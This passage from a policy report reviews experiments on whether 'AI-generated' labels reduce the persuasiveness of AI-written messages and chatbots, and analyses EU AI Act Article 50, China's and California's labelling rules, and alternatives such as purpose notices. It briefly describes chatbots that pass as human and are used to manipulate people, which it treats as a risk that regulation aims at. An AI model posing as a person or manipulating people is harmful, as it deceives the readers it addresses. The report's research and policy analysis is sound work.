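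*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that found a similar gap between trust and influence. A misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning about AI-generated information lowered their trust in such information but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article. The Gallegos experiment could not test reliance on misleading text because its messages had been corrected.

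Disclosures may work when they give people a reason to be on guard, even if they don't reveal a purpose. The partisan warning revealed no purpose, but it gave people a reason to think the chatbot was biased against their side. The intent disclosure and the manipulation notices also gave people a reason to be on guard. A sycophancy warning describes a chatbot that is too much on the user's side, and people may have little desire to resist that. This explanation fits the four experiments, but it is only a guess because they differ so much in topic, chatbot and outcome.

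### Why does a plain AI label do so little?

Boissin and colleagues think people are persuaded by the facts, so it matters little who presents them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest the same for their messages. This would explain why identical arguments often persuade equally well under different labels. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts in every group, and its effect still fell by half when people knew its goal. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side has reason to wonder which facts it left out. The content probably explains much of why labeled messages still persuade, but the source matters too.

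Another explanation is that people already know the message comes from an AI, so the label adds nothing new. This is convincing for chatbots that make no effort to seem human, since nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognized the AI without help. It is less convincing for written text such as the Gallegos messages. Most readers in the no-label condition did not identify those as AI-written, so the label must have been new information to many people. The label also changed how Wang and colleagues' readers rated accuracy, but it barely changed their support for the policy.

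The main evidence that the source matters only on some topics, such as health, is the difference between Ballot and colleagues' results and those of Boissin and colleagues. Two other experiments don't fit that pattern. Goel and colleagues found that a human expert had an advantage on political beliefs too, including claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In Xu and colleagues' health experiment, messages with the AI label did about as well as messages with no label.

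The results seem to depend more on what the AI label is compared with than on the topic. Gallegos, Wang, Xu, Ibrahim, Rauchfleisch and their colleagues all compared an AI label with no label, and none found that the label significantly reduced influence. The differences are larger when people believe that a human or a health authority is speaking. Even this advantage is not reliable. The "expert" in Boissin and colleagues' experiment had none, perhaps because fewer than half of the participants clearly took it for a human. If the advantage is real, passing an AI off as a person would increase its persuasiveness more than leaving off the label, which would have little effect.

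## What does the evidence mean for laws that require AI labels?

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for passing an AI off as a person and for leaving AI-written text unlabeled. Both are in Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026.

### What the rules require

The chatbot rule applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name. They must design any system that talks with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The text rule applies to deployers, the people and organizations that use an AI system professionally. They must disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility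 for it. The full wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

A separate rule requires providers to add a machine-readable mark, which readers can't see, to the text, images, audio and video their systems generate.

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts opinions as information for the public, and politics, public health and consumer safety as matters of public interest, so a persuasive message about a policy would normally fall under the rule on text. The exception for human review applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI is not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI makes substantive changes afterward. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's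 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency rules unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to add the machine-readable marks, though that deadline has now passed.

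In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that describes what the visible label should look like. The label's main element is the letters "AI", and for text it should appear at the top or near the headline, where people will notice it without clicking on anything. The code adds no duties to those in the Act. Organizations that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in their own way.

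China's rules are broader. Since September 2025, they have required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with penalties for removing a label or putting one on human-made content (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, *Implied Authenticity Effect*). California's 2024 AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Congress considered an AI Labeling Act and an AI Disclosure Act in 2023 but passed neither. President Biden's executive order that year promoted watermarking, but the Trump administration repealed it in 2025.

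Suppose a campaign group had an AI write the message on college athletes' pay from the Gallegos experiment and posted it online. The group would need a label in China, and California's Act would not apply. In the EU, whether it needed a label would depend on whether anyone had checked the text. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages by hand, so those messages might have been exempt if a publisher had taken responsibility for them.

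The EU rule on text would also not apply if the group sent the message privately to a few people. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt too, though the law firm William Fry notes that this exemption is narrow. It would not protect someone who shared a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) of a local politician to criticize the politician's decisions. If a chatbot made the same argument in conversation, the chatbot rule would apply only if it was not obvious that the chatbot was an AI. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognized the chatbot without a label, so a provider could argue that such a system needs no notice.

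The exception for reviewed text may protect readers better than the label does. A publisher who checks the facts to avoid the label removes invented statistics. If the publisher only adds the label, the statistics stay, and the experiments give little reason to think that readers will discount them. But accurate text can still be one-sided, and the reviewer may well work for the campaign behind it.

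### Pictures and arguments

The evidence gives some support to California's decision to cover pictures and recordings but not text in its AI labeling law. A picture loses its value as evidence when people learn that an AI made it, but learning that an AI wrote an argument doesn't change the reasons it gives.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* tested image labels on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. The researchers compared labels that described how the image was made with labels that warned it could mislead people. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.24), and a label calling the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27 (0.16 to 0.37). In the second, a label that both identified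 the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 (0.24 to 0.44).

So a plain notice reduces the influence of a misleading picture, and a warning can reduce it further. But all the images were misleading, so the experiments can't show whether the labels would also make people doubt an AI-generated picture that illustrates something true.

Some text works as evidence too. A product review or a patient's account of a treatment persuades readers because it comes from someone who had the experience, which an AI did not. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to weaken personal appeals more than factual ones, but they didn't test personal appeals. A law that exempts all text also exempts invented testimony, where a label might be quite effective.

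### What labels are for

Lawmakers could want labels for at least four reasons: to make AI messages less persuasive, to let people make an informed choice about what they read, to help trace where content came from, or to limit its spread. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether labels achieve the first. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, they say that labels may still improve transparency and help people make more informed decisions.

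The EU's aims are mixed. The European Commission describes the transparency rules as a response to "risks of deception and manipulation", which suggests the rules are meant to make people harder to manipulate. But under the code of practice, the label informs people about the content's origin and is not meant to tell them whether to trust it. By that standard, a label works if readers learn that an AI wrote the text, even if they still agree with it. The null result is a problem only for the more ambitious aim of reducing manipulation.

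Labels do inform people who notice them. In the Gallegos experiment, most people shown an AI label believed that an AI had written the message, compared with fewer than a third of those shown no label.

The machine-readable mark is more useful than the visible label for tracing content, because platforms and investigators can search for it automatically. But Rijo (2026) points out in *AI disclosure label* that people can remove such marks. This is especially easy with text, which anyone can retype or paraphrase.

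There is little evidence that AI labels discourage people from sharing content. In the experiments on misleading images, the "AI-generated" label changed willingness to share by −0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, and neither change was significant. The three labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on willingness to share their messages. Both teams asked people what they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

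### What could go wrong in practice

The experiments tested what happens when people see a label, but deceptive publishers have an incentive to leave it off. About 190 organizations had signed the EU code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the section on machine-readable marks. The Commission's examples of signatories to the section on visible labels include Bulgari, Iberdrola and Lufthansa, which are unlikely to publish covert propaganda. A foreign influence operation can run a freely downloadable model and ignore both sections. To punish a domestic publisher, a regulator may have to show that an AI wrote the text and dispute the publisher's claim that an employee reviewed it.

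Readers may also miss the label. In a German experiment on nutrition texts, reported in November 2026, only about 42% of the AI-label group recalled that the text had named any source. Gallegos and colleagues made their label hard to miss, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. A small icon near a headline will usually get less attention, and a label can't change the opinions of people who overlook it.

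Another worry is that people will start to trust whatever has no label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this with 877 German Instagram users, who saw 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief that the event had really happened fell by about 0.09 points for labeled images and rose by 0.019 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.031) for unlabeled images.

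This side effect is small and partly welcome, because trust in authentic photographs rose by 0.024 points. The rise for unlabeled AI images was 0.011 points and not significant. Even if unlabeled AI images gained the full 0.019, labels would still lower average belief in AI images as long as at least one in five had a label. This assumes that the side effect stays the same size when labels are rarer. Belief in the most deceptive images may still rise, however, because they are probably the least likely to have a label.

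Nobody seems to have tested whether labels have the same side effect on persuasive text. If they do, readers who take a missing label as proof of a human author will often be wrong, because the EU's exception lets much AI-written text go unlabeled once someone has reviewed it.

Labels can also make people trust accurate texts less and false ones more. In an experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight social media posts about food safety and disease, all written by GPT-4. Four were accurate and four repeated false rumors. A red notice that the post had been "detected as being generated by AI" lowered the accurate posts' credibility ratings by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the false posts' ratings.

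If this result holds up, it is a strong argument against plain labels on health information. But it comes from one experiment with eight posts, which measured credibility rather than belief. It also conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. The experiment's researchers suggest that Chinese readers see AI as objective, which could make a false claim seem more factual. The label's wording may also have contributed, since some readers could have taken "detected" to mean that someone had checked the post.

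### The case for keeping labels

People may reasonably want to know whether a person or a machine is addressing them, even if the answer doesn't change their opinion. The chatbot rule also prevents a more persuasive form of deception. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the same model reduced belief in conspiracy theories more when people thought it was human. The size of that difference is uncertain, but a chatbot used to manipulate people could also be more persuasive if they thought it was human.

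The null result is also an argument for labels, because it suggests that writers can disclose their use of AI without losing much influence. For example, a health agency could label an accurate leaflet that it wrote with AI. The effect of labels is less certain for health messages than for the policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested, because the Chinese experiment on flu vaccines could not rule out a moderate loss of influence.

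Labeling also has drawbacks. Rijo writes that Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024 and applied it to real photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. PPC Land reports that Google signed the EU code but warned that more complex regulation could work against Europe's goals of competitiveness and simpler rules. These problems are reasons to design labels carefully, but they seem modest next to the benefit of identifying fake pictures and chatbots that pose as people.

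### What could be added

Gallegos and colleagues recommend further research and alternatives to labels, including media literacy education and deamplification (platforms showing AI-generated content to fewer people). Their experiment tested neither alternative.

Media literacy lessons could teach people to check claims and notice what an argument leaves out. This would help with human propaganda too, and would not depend on publishers complying. But the lessons take years to reach a whole population, and the people who most need them may not attend. Teaching people about AI could also make labels less effective. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the label had less effect on readers' judgments of an article's accuracy if they had first seen a short explanation of generative AI. Lessons that only make people suspicious would also lead them to reject accurate messages, including the ones Gallegos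 and colleagues used.

Deamplification reduces how many people see AI-generated content, so it does not depend on changing how readers respond to it. It does require platforms to identify AI text, and the easiest to identify is what honest publishers have labeled. If labels shrink their audience, publishers will have a reason to hide their use of AI. Platforms would also reduce the reach of accurate and useful writing unless they judged each message on its merits, which is expensive and invites accusations of political bias. Limiting only coordinated networks of fake accounts would avoid some of these problems, because it targets deception rather than the use of AI.

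Lawmakers could also require publishers to disclose who is behind a message and what it is for. EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, does part of this for political ads, which must be identifiable as such and name their sponsor and any election, referendum or legislation they concern. These duties apply whether a person or an AI wrote the ad, in addition to any duties under the AI Act. They do not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so an influence operation can try to avoid them by posing as ordinary citizens.

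Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU in 2025, and both blamed the regulation's requirements. Campaigns lost two of their main ways to reach voters openly, and some may turn to channels that are harder to monitor.

Naming the sponsor may not be enough either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot presented itself as campaign outreach in every group, but its effect fell by about half only when participants also read the intent disclosure, which revealed its goal. This is the best evidence for any addition to AI labels, but it comes from a single experiment. Regulation 2024/900 does not require such a notice.

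A law could require a purpose notice, but enforcing it would be difficult. The researchers chose their chatbot's instructions, but a regulator would need access to a company's private prompts, which can change between conversations. A campaign could also describe its purpose as "informing voters", and proving otherwise would take an investigation. Purpose notices might also weaken beneficial persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warning made people less willing to give up an economic misconception, and a notice that a chatbot is meant to change people's minds about vaccines could similarly protect false beliefs.
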